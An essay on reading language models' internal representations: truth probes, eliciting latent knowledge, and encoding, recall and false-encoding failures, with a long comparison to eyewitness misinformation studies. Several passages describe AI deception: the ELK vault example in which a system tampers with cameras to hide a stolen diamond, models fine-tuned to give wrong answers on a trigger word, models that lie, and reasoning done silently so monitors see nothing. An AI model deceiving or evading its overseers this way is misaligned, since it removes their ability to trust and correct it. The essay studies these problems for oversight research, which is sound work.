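# Whether reading an AI model's internal representations can recover truths it never encoded faithfully

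## What it means to read a model's knowledge, and how a truth can be missing

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next, and "Paris" is the most likely. Whatever it has learned about France is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the predictions. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the model computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. It computes them in a series of layers, each working on the results of the layer before. Nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers, so anyone who wants to know what they represent has to find out by experiment.

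Researchers read a model's internal representations because its output can be false while something inside it tracks the truth. Someone who could read those representations would catch the mismatch. But this only works if the model encoded the truth. It may never have stored the fact, or may have stored a falsehood instead, and then even a perfect reading would find either nothing or the falsehood.

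For now, overseers have an easier option than reading a model's internal representations. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that text for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, treats this as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the institute's technical results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition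 student an estimated 40 minutes, while the ceiling for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Solving a problem this way leaves no text for a monitor to check, but it does leave activations.

### Probes and how researchers score them

The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. To build a linear probe, a researcher collects a few thousand statements whose truth nobody disputes ("Lisbon is in Portugal", "Lisbon is in Peru"), feeds each one to the model, and records the activations at one layer, often at the statement's last word. Call that list of numbers *h*. The probe has its own list of weights *w*, one for each activation, plus a constant *b*, and it turns *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

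*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts the weights so that *p* moves toward 1 on the true statements and toward 0 on the false ones. (Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p* over the true statements and −log(1 − *p*) over the false ones.) The model's own parameters don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on statements it wasn't trained on, ideally about another subject, since a probe trained only on cities may have picked up something specific to cities.

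A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers keep it this simple on purpose because a bigger classifier might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model.

Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), sometimes shortened to AUC. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. For example, three true statements might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

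AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks statements, so even a probe with an AUROC of 1.0 can't be used as an alarm until somebody picks a sensible cut-off. It is also an average over the test set, so a probe can reach 0.99 over ten thousand statements and still be wrong about one of them. Because people labelled the test set, a mistake they share with the model counts as a correct answer.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

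Probes are one approach to a wider problem, which is how to get a model to report its knowledge when people can't trust or check its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and researchers have since called it ELK.

Their running example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, with an AI system in charge. At the core of the system is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for action sequences whose forecasts look good to people. Some protect the diamond. Others lose it and tamper with the camera so that the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there.

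The predictor arguably "knows" the difference, because in the tampering case it forecasts the faked footage correctly, and it could hardly do that without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. So the task is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal computation.

People can supply training answers only for easy cases, where they can see what happened. Two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to spot, which is the case the reporter was meant for. If people mislabel any easy cases, training favours the human simulator,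 because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tried a series of fixes and found a counterexample to each, though Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

ARC doesn't formally define "know", but it lists informal signs of knowledge. These include some feature of the model's computation robustly correlating with the fact, and that correlation being part of why the model predicts well. ARC counts a model as a solution if it never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A model that has stored a falsehood and reports it meets that condition. This is intentional, because ELK is about getting a model to report honestly what it has stored, and the problem assumes that what it has stored is correct.

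A commenter on the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, imagined the tampering feeding the sensors a simulation so complete that the model treats the robbed vault and the safe vault as the same state. The commenter argued that the model's picture of the world would then no longer contain any latent knowledge of the difference. Someone replied that the model had to reason about the tampering to bring it about. That is a decent answer for the vault, but it doesn't apply to a fact the model only read about.

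### One bridge, four cases

Suppose, to invent a fact of that sort, that the Wenlow Bridge opened in 1934. If an overseer asks a model for the year and doesn't get 1934, there are four different possible reasons, and each leaves its own pattern, at least in a clean case.

| Case | What the model has stored | Reply to the plain question | Replies to other wordings | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
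| Withheld truth | 1934, in usable form | 1937, or a refusal | Wrong whenever the trigger for withholding is present | High for 1934 |
| Recall failure | 1934, hard to reach | A wrong year, or "I don't know" | 1934, given the right cue | Often unclear, sometimes high for 1934 |
| Encoding failure | No year | A guess | Usually a scatter of guesses | Unrelated to the real year |
| False encoding | 1937 | 1937 | 1937, with arithmetic to match | High for 1937 |

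A model can withhold a truth without a motive, simply as a result of its training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers made models "quirky" by fine-tuning them (training them further) to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the middle layers recovered the correct answers in the "Bob" prompts, even on problems harder than any in the probes' training set. This is good evidence that a probe can find a truth that the output contradicts. The experiment also ensures that there is a truth to find, since the same models still answer correctly when "Bob" is absent.

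Recall failure can look like withholding, and it is common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and either let it continue or asked the question directly. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's gradable replies to either task were right. They counted it as *known* only if the model passed a harder test by giving mostly right answers to four separate questions, two in each direction. For the bridge, one direction would be "When did the Wenlow Bridge open?" and the other "Which bridge over the Wen opened in 1934?"

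The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without written-out or hidden "thinking" before the answer. Letting the models think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't produce directly. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they chose from a list of options. So an overseer who tries one wording and gets 1937 has learned rather little. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out some of the knowledge that earlier work thought was reachable only through a model's internals. If so, a high probe score alongside a wrong answer does not show that the model was withholding anything.

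Encoding failure looks rare in these figures, at 2–5% for the best models. But the benchmark draws on Wikipedia, which developers probably take care to include in training, and it leaves out facts that change over time. The failure rate would be far higher for facts from a parish council's minutes or from last week's events. The usual sign of encoding failure is that the model's answers vary when the question is repeated. Asked ten times when a bridge opened, it might give 1921, 1948 and 1930. This sign is not dependable, because a model with nothing stored about Wenlow may still give the same plausible year each time if most bridges in the region date from it. A probe is no more dependable, because it computes a score from whatever activations it receives and will score "opened in 1934" whether or not the fact appeared in the model's training data.

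False encoding is difficult to detect because the model handles the false date exactly as it handles its true facts. It gives 1937 under every wording, and when asked how old the bridge was in 1950, it answers 13. A probe that works well on other statements therefore scores 1937 as true. The scheme in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* has no separate category for false encoding. It grades every reply against the correct answer, so it puts a model that confidently repeats 1937 in the same category as a model that has stored nothing.

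An overseer can often notice a blank, but a stored falsehood has all the signs of knowledge. If the model also stores the truth, a cue or a probe may still recover it. If it stores only the falsehood, only evidence from outside the model can expose the error, such as a newspaper from the day of the opening or the date on the foundation stone.

### A witness who was not there

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, storage and recall. Encoding is when something enters memory. A passer-by who watches a driver's face during a hit-and-run and never looks at the number plate has not encoded the plate, so no interviewer can recover it later, though pressing the witness may produce a guess. During storage, a memory can fade or take on material from elsewhere. For example, misleading information after an event makes witnesses less accurate, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.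 Recall is getting the memory back out, and it can fail while the memory is still there, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Calderon and colleagues took the terms "encoding" and "recall" from psychology, and they compare the gains from thinking to the tip-of-the-tongue state.

The analogy is useful, but it fails at the first step because the passer-by saw the car, while a language model has seen only text about cars and bridges. That text is testimony, written by people who watched the ribbon-cutting, read the plaque, or copied someone who had. People also write many false things, so the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the true one, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out.

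The bridge case also differs from ARC's vault in what training rewards. The vault's predictor makes better forecasts by tracking the tampering, so training pushes it to represent the truth. But a language model makes better predictions by tracking the year that documents give. If they all give 1937, training rewards 1937, and a model that somehow stored 1934 would make worse predictions as a result.

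Error can enter in four places. It may already be in the source text: a local paper confuses the opening with a repainting in 1937, and a dozen websites copy the paper. Or the text is right and training garbles it, perhaps because the Wenlow Bridge comes up only once in the whole collection and the model blends it with a famous bridge downstream. Later training is another way in. Developers go on adjusting a model after its first long run through text, and new documents that treat 1937 as settled can displace the old year or put a rival beside it. (Later training can also bend the answers and leave the stored fact alone. EleutherAI mentions research in which models became less truthful after training on human feedback, unless developers took steps against it.)

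The fourth place is the reading itself. A question that mentions 1937 may prompt the answer 1937. A probe trained on wrong labels learns the wrong distinction, and ARC's human simulator is a reading instrument that returns people's own beliefs to them. False material that enters through later training or the reader is contamination, because it arrives after the original record.

How much an overseer can repair depends on where the error came in. If the overseer misread the model, the record inside it is still intact, and a better question or probe may recover the truth. If later training introduced the error, a developer who kept an earlier copy of the model can compare the two. Asking a model a question doesn't change its parameters, so an overseer can test the same record with a thousand wordings of the question, which isn't possible with a human witness. But if every source the model read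 gave the wrong year, 1937, neither an earlier copy nor a reworded question can recover the right one.

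## What information theory and the philosophy of belief allow

An overseer who asks a model when the Wenlow Bridge opened gets an answer three steps removed from the event. People wrote documents about the opening, training turned the documents into a model, and a reader (a person asking questions, or a probe) turns the model's activations into an answer. Information theory, the mathematics of signals and noise, limits how much information about the event can reach the answer.

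### The data processing inequality

Write *W* for the fact about the world, *D* for the documents, *M* for the model and *R* for the reader's output:

*W* → *D* → *M* → *R*

The arrows mean that each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. The bridge affects training only through the documents, and the reader can learn about the documents only through the model.

The mutual information between two things, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, on average. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The data processing inequality then states:

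*I*(*W*;*R*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*D*)

Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the camera never captured. Similarly, a probe can make the model's information usable, but no probe can extract more information about the world than the model's representations contain, which is *I*(*W*;*M*).

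The inequality holds only while the model is the reader's sole source. If the reader also looks up a newspaper from 1934, information about the bridge can reach the answer without passing through the model.

### A worked example

Take a fact with two possible values, such as whether the bridge opened before 1936, and suppose that both are equally likely at the outset. The documents are right 90% of the time. The model stores what they say with 95% fidelity. Errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The model's record then matches the world with probability

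0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The second term covers the lucky cases in which the model garbles a wrong document and lands on the truth.

With even odds and symmetric errors, an error rate *e* leaves 1 − *H*(*e*) bits of information, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). The documents (*e* = 0.10) carry 0.53 bits about the world and the model (*e* = 0.14) carries 0.42. A source that is right nine times in ten carries only about half a bit because nothing marks its wrong answers, so every answer is somewhat doubtful.

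If the overseer has a perfect probe, one that returns exactly what the model has stored, its output will agree with the documents on 95% of the test statements and with the facts on 86%. A researcher who labels those statements from the same documents will measure the probe's accuracy as 95%.

Over 1,000 such facts, the documents are wrong about 100, and the model faithfully copies 95 of those errors. It also garbles 45 facts that the documents had right. That makes 140 wrong records, and a check against the documents catches only 45 of them. (It also flags five records that are right by luck.)

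Repetition can correct some of these errors. Suppose the model holds three separate records of the date and the reader takes a majority vote. If three writers each checked the date independently, the vote is right about 95% of the time. If all three records come from websites that copied one local paper, the vote removes most of the model's garbling but none of the paper's mistakes, and is right about 89% of the time. Adding more copies can't raise that above 90%, and the same limit applies to a vote among several models trained on those websites.

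### Noise, inversion and absence

Random noise is only one way for a record to go wrong. Here it is beside two others, with the same documents in each case:

| Case | Record matches documents | Record matches world | Information about the world | Best possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in 5% of records | 95% | 86% | 0.42 bits | 86% |
| Every record inverted | 0% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 90%, after flipping |
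| No stored trace | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

The inverted record is the most informative of the three, because a reader who knows about the inversion can undo it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster whose stock tips all come from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says.

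Recovering the truth from a source that is always wrong requires outside evidence that it is wrong. When a probe is trained on labelled statements, the labels provide that evidence, and training gives the weights the opposite sign. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced, uses no labels. The probe is trained on pairs of statements ("the earth is flat", "the earth is not flat") to give each pair scores that add up to 1 and lie far apart. Swapping the two scores in every pair meets those conditions equally well, so someone still has to determine which end of the scale means "true".

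The labels must also cover the kind of facts the model inverted. If a model has inverted only its facts about bridges, labels for capital cities won't reveal the inversion. Flipping an answer also recovers the truth only when there are two possible answers. Learning that "1937" is wrong doesn't reveal the correct year, unless the model's dates are all off by the same amount.

Where the model has no trace of the fact, no reading beats a guess.

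### Recovering a lost fact from its neighbours

The best case for recovery starts from the fact that the ceiling in the inequality depends on everything the model has stored, while the 86% in the example was for a single record. Suppose other documents mention that the Wenlow Bridge was three years old when the flood of 1937 reached it. A model that has lost the opening date, or never had it, can still get 1934 by subtraction.

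Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer holds some fact, for privacy or copyright reasons. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a fact as deeply unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the remaining facts by any set of rules. By the same reasoning, an overseer can deduce a lost fact if the surviving facts and the rules imply it.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much deleting a fact from a model damages the other facts that support it, using facts from the Harry Potter books. For example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both. For each of two open models, the researchers chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths of this kind, deleted them by five methods, and scored the damage to the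 paths from 0 to 1. In Google's Gemma 4 the scores ran from 0.11 to 0.57, which means much of the support survived. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 they ran from 0.56 to 0.84, which means that deleting the chosen facts alone did a lot of damage to the facts supporting them.

The score measures the model's confidence in the premises, not whether it draws the conclusion. The sample is also about as favourable as possible, because facts about the family trees in a famous series support one another far more than facts about the history of a minor bridge.

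Reading the model's internals did help with the search. Wang and colleagues used a tool that turns middle-layer activations into words, and found related characters that the model's written answers had left out. Adding these characters raised the share of target facts for which the search found a usable path from 76% to 93% in Gemma and from 91% to 96% in Qwen. Probing for facts related to a lost one may therefore be a better use of an overseer's time than probing for the lost fact itself.

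Inference compounds errors, though. If two premises are each right 86% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right only 74% of the time. A single inference from two premises is therefore less reliable than a direct record of the same quality. It becomes useful when the direct record is missing, or when several inferences from different sources give the same year.

A model can also make the inference during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and a place named only "City 50337". No training document identified the place. Afterwards, the model could name it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning. So a fact that appears in no document may still be in the model. However, the results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. The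 model also had about 5,000 measurements for each hidden city, whereas the training data might contain only two for an obscure bridge.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the developers of talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, want to know whether a model trained only on writing up to 1911 could derive general relativity. That is at least conceivable, because the physics of 1911 already contained many of the clues, but nothing written in 1911 implies the year in which a county council would open a bridge.

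### When a contradiction exposes a falsehood

Related facts can also reveal a stored error. If the model stores 1937 as the bridge's opening year but also stores that a bus was photographed crossing it in 1935, one of the two must be wrong, though the conflict alone doesn't show which.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training settles such conflicts in favour of the truth. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to that solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

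When the errors were random, the models had a modest preference for the correct solution. A model with 86 million parameters favoured it in 59% of comparisons, and models with up to 3 billion did so in about 55–57%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared, and the larger models favoured the correct solution in about 50% of comparisons. Their preference then depended on how often each rule appeared. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, the model favoured it in 90%.

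The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. The models favored the truth over this rule by 56% to 44%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. These models are tiny by current standards and saw little except arithmetic and algebra, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier model. I expect the direction of the results will, at least for plain training without any reasoning about the sources.

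In the bridge example, a dozen websites that each give a different wrong year therefore do less harm than a dozen that all give 1937. Documents written to implant a false belief agree with one another by design, so they are like errors that follow a consistent rule.

A contradiction is most useful when there is some reason to trust one side of it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models were trained on further data that supported reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones, and then absorbed more from the reliable sources. A model has no such help when a falsehood comes with its own supporting falsehoods (a flood date moved to 1940, a photograph redated to 1938).

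### What a truth probe tracks

So far we have assumed that the probe reads the model's record faithfully. A real probe that separates true statements from false ones could be tracking whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether people commonly say it. "Believes" here means only that the model represents the statement as true and uses it that way. All three agree for "Lisbon is in Portugal", but not for the date of the Wenlow Bridge, which is 1934 although the model believes, and people commonly say, that it is 1937.

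The way researchers choose test statements makes it hard to tell whether a probe tracks truth, common belief or what textbooks say. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe needs statements people can label with confidence, and most of those are true, widely believed and in the textbooks. One dataset they examined included the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but doubtful. When labels follow common belief instead of truth, a probe that tracks common belief scores higher than one that tracks truth.

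Their experiments show how easily a probe can learn the wrong property. Probes trained on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, were about 82% accurate on a set of scientific facts. On negated versions ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes were partly ignoring it. Adding other negated statements to the training set raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

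Contrast-consistent search did no better in their hands, at 50–57%. Its probes met the coherence conditions almost perfectly, in two of the three layers by detecting which sentence in each pair contained a negation. Better training data may cure that particular fault, but coherence can't single out truth even in principle. Let *x* be a statement and *P*(*x*) the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

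Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore gives a statement and its opposite scores that add up to 1, just as a probe for truth does.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained to predict the next word. In their view, researchers who say it has none, because all it does is predict, confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Experiments would have to show whether a given model does something similar.

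The same two philosophers later set out what such an experiment should look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives matching results for rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects.
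- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it. If they push the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, it was probably using that representation. Similarly, they could push "the bridge opened in 1937" toward "false" and check whether the model still gives the bridge's age in 1950 as 13.

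A false date can pass all of this, since the model handles it like a true one and the accuracy test applies only to subjects that researchers have already checked. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since whoever controls the training data could, like Descartes' demon, trick a model into terrible beliefs. They rejected the idea because reasonableness is harder to test. They plan to find true beliefs first and extend the method to false ones later. That order is sensible, but in this case an overseer needs the extension.

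Later experiments suggest that probes track more than what a model is about to output. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and probed them on claims that the figure would have accepted but that are false today. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05.

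But those outdated claims scored 0.43 after the training, so most of that score must predate it. One explanation is that the probe gives an intermediate score to any claim that many texts once asserted, though plausible falsehoods of any kind might score the same. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Changes in the scores also didn't match changes in behaviour. A deeper form of character training led the model to defend the outdated claims 62% of the time when challenged, but raised their scores by only 0.12.

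There is also a theory of why a model would separate true from false, and it favours the "commonly said" reading. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false, because this improved its predictions of what came next. In such a setting, recognising the kind of text that tends to be reliable helps a model predict. If all the reliable-looking documents about Wenlow give 1937, the model will place 1937 on the "true" side.

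A lie detector should target belief, because a liar says the opposite of what it believes, whatever the facts are. Testing one therefore requires a model whose beliefs are already known. *Did you lie?* reports that most existing test models don't meet this requirement, and introduces 13 newly trained ones whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on ones that had only been told to lie.

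### A dictionary that makes any answer true

ARC's reporter, the component that answers questions using a predictor's internal computation, has a deeper version of this problem. Even if training could guarantee an honest translator and rule out the human simulator, the translator would still have to learn which English words correspond to which parts of the network, and it could learn this only from its teacher's answers.

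Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in the standard formal language of logic is true under some interpretation of its words. Training a dictionary between words and a network's representations can therefore select whichever interpretation makes the teacher right. If the teacher's answer is 1937 and the network holds 1934, a dictionary that links the word "1937" to the network's representation of 1934 makes the teacher's answer count as true. The network can't object to this mistranslation, as a human speaker soon would.

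Collecting more answers and penalising complicated dictionaries would remove many bad dictionaries, since an arbitrary mapping should fail on new questions. But these measures wouldn't rule out a reporter that has learned a general procedure for building a new dictionary to fit whatever the teacher is likely to say.

A second reply is to restrict the dictionary's form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show why some restriction is essential in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied a standard test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm, in which researchers map the network's activations onto the algorithm's steps. They proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they matched randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for a grammatical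 task with 100% accuracy.

The proof fails if only linear mappings are allowed, which is a good argument for linear probes. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly. Linear probes can also overfit, because a probe with several thousand weights can usually fit any set of labels on a smaller number of statements.

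A third reply is to stop relying on the teacher's view of the world. Developers could instead train the reporter on the findings of people who work out what each part of a network does, and could follow the network's concepts from early in training, while they are still simple. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes those people made, but at least it would be learning from the network's structure. If this worked, the reporter would accurately report the model's date for the Wenlow Bridge, even though that date is wrong.

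## Laboratory experiments on misled witnesses

Psychologists have studied false records in human memory for about fifty years. In the usual experiment, people watch slides or a film of an accident or a theft, some of them then read a false detail about it, and everyone takes a memory test. The experimenters made the slides, so they know what each witness saw, and a control group shows how well people remember when nobody misleads them. But the experimenters can't observe a memory directly, so they have to infer from the answers whether the true detail was never stored, has been lost, or is still stored but the witness recalls the false one instead.

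### Details that never enter memory

Much of what happens in front of a witness never reaches memory. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024) describes experiments in which people later accepted more false details if the scene was visually crowded or their attention was divided. Some researchers conclude that misinformation often fills a gap in memory rather than altering an existing memory.

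Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have estimated the effects of several other conditions. They usually report the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. When about half the witnesses answer correctly, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is roughly 5 percentage points.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) found that high stress lowered both identification of the culprit and recall of details, each with an effect size of 0.31, or about 15 percentage points. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect* (Steblay, 1992) found that a visible weapon impaired descriptions of the person holding it (effect size 0.55) more than identification of that person in a line-up (0.13). The usual explanation is that people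 look at the weapon. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) found that people were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for a familiar one if it belonged to another race.

Stress and weapons affect a witness during the event, so they most likely impair encoding, although a low score on a later test doesn't prove that encoding failed.

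Experimenters can also adjust how much people encode by changing the viewing time. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, describe a study in which people tested a day or more later saw each slide for 5 seconds, while people tested in the same session saw each for only 0.3 seconds. With longer viewing, the same-session group would have scored too close to perfect to show any effect.

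### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the best-known experiments on misled witnesses. In the first, 195 students watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half of them saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign. For about half the students, that question mentioned the wrong sign. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, they saw the stop-sign and yield-sign slides side by side and chose the one they remembered.

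Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly. Of the misled students, 41% did.

That gap overstates the harm, because the 75% group had received a correct reminder. A second experiment added a group whose question didn't mention a sign. In that group, 19 of 30 people (63%) chose correctly, compared with 13 of 30 misled people (43%) and 21 of 30 reminded people (70%). In another experiment, the misleading text replaced one object with another, such as a pair of skis with a shovel. People chose correctly 71% of the time without misinformation and 55% with it. Misinformation therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 to 20 percentage points compared with no information.

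Loftus and colleagues checked whether the students had remembered the right sign but chosen the other to please the experimenter. They told people afterwards that the questionnaire might have misled them, and asked separately what they had seen and what they had read. People could then easily say "I saw a stop sign, but the question said yield". Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12%) gave fully accurate answers.

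To test whether viewers had noticed the sign in the first place, another 90 people saw the slides and immediately filled in a sketch of the scene. Overall, 45% drew the correct sign. About a third did so when the sketch showed an empty road, and over half when it included a car near the junction, which drew attention to that corner. Many people given the empty road had presumably stored the sign but didn't think to draw it. This is good evidence that about half of the viewers encoded the sign, but it doesn't show whether the other half did.

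In an experiment with 648 students, 46% of misled students chose correctly if they read the false detail right after the slides, but only 31.5% did if they read it just before the test. By then the original memory had weakened, since students given no information about the sign were guessing after two days. Students who read the false detail late were also more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

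Loftus and colleagues offered two explanations for these results. The false sign might have replaced the true one in memory, or both might still be there, with the false one recalled instead of the true one. They said they couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right. Loftus later argued for replacement, and for some years that was the dominant view.

### How scores can fall without any memory loss

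In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) objected that the choice between the two signs can't show memory loss. Suppose 40% of people remember the sign and the other 60% have forgotten it or never took it in. In the control group, those 60% guess and half of them guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

Now suppose the experimenter misleads a similar group without altering anyone's memory of the true sign. Of the 60% who don't remember that sign, say half remember reading about the false one. They choose the false sign because it is the only one they know of. The other half guess as before, so 15% of the whole group guesses correctly and the score drops to 55%. If a quarter of the people who remember the true sign (10% of the group) also remember the false one and trust the experimenter's version over their own, the score drops further,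 to 45%.

| Group | Remember the true sign and choose it | Don't remember it, guess right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Misled, gaps filled by the suggestion | 40% | 15% | 55% |
| Misled, and some also defer to the experimenter | 30% | 15% | 45% |

In every row, 40% of people still have the memory. A score of 45% is close to what Loftus, Miller and Burns found, so their result could have occurred without misinformation damaging any memories. The debriefing question doesn't show that memories were damaged either, because it can detect only people who remember both signs and knowingly give the wrong one. Someone who never noticed the original sign and learned of the other from the question would sincerely report having seen the one in the question.

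### Taking the false answer off the test

McCloskey and Zaragoza addressed this problem by changing the test options. In their slides, a maintenance man repairs a chair in an office and steals some money and a calculator. One slide shows a tool, such as a hammer. A written account then calls it a screwdriver for the misled group and just "a tool" for the controls. Instead of the usual choice between hammer and screwdriver, the modified test offers hammer and wrench, and no wrench appeared in the slides or the account.

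Because the screwdriver is no longer an option, people who adopted it have to guess, like everyone else who doesn't remember the hammer. People who remember the hammer can pick it without contradicting the experimenter. The misled group should therefore score the same as the controls if misinformation leaves memory alone, and worse if it destroys or blocks the memory of the hammer.

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments. According to figures that Payne and colleagues collected, the controls averaged 74.5% correct and the misled groups 71.5%, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. With the same slides, misled groups did much worse than controls, as usual, when the screwdriver was back among the options. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impairs memory for the original event.

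The weakness of the modified test is that guessing hides half of any loss. If a proportion *r* of people remember the hammer and the rest guess, the score is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2

Suppose misinformation erases the memory in 10% of people. Then *r* falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the score falls from 70% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap, an experimenter needs roughly 1,400 answers in each group, far more than a typical experiment in this field collects. So six non-significant results are only weak evidence that misinformation doesn't erase memories.

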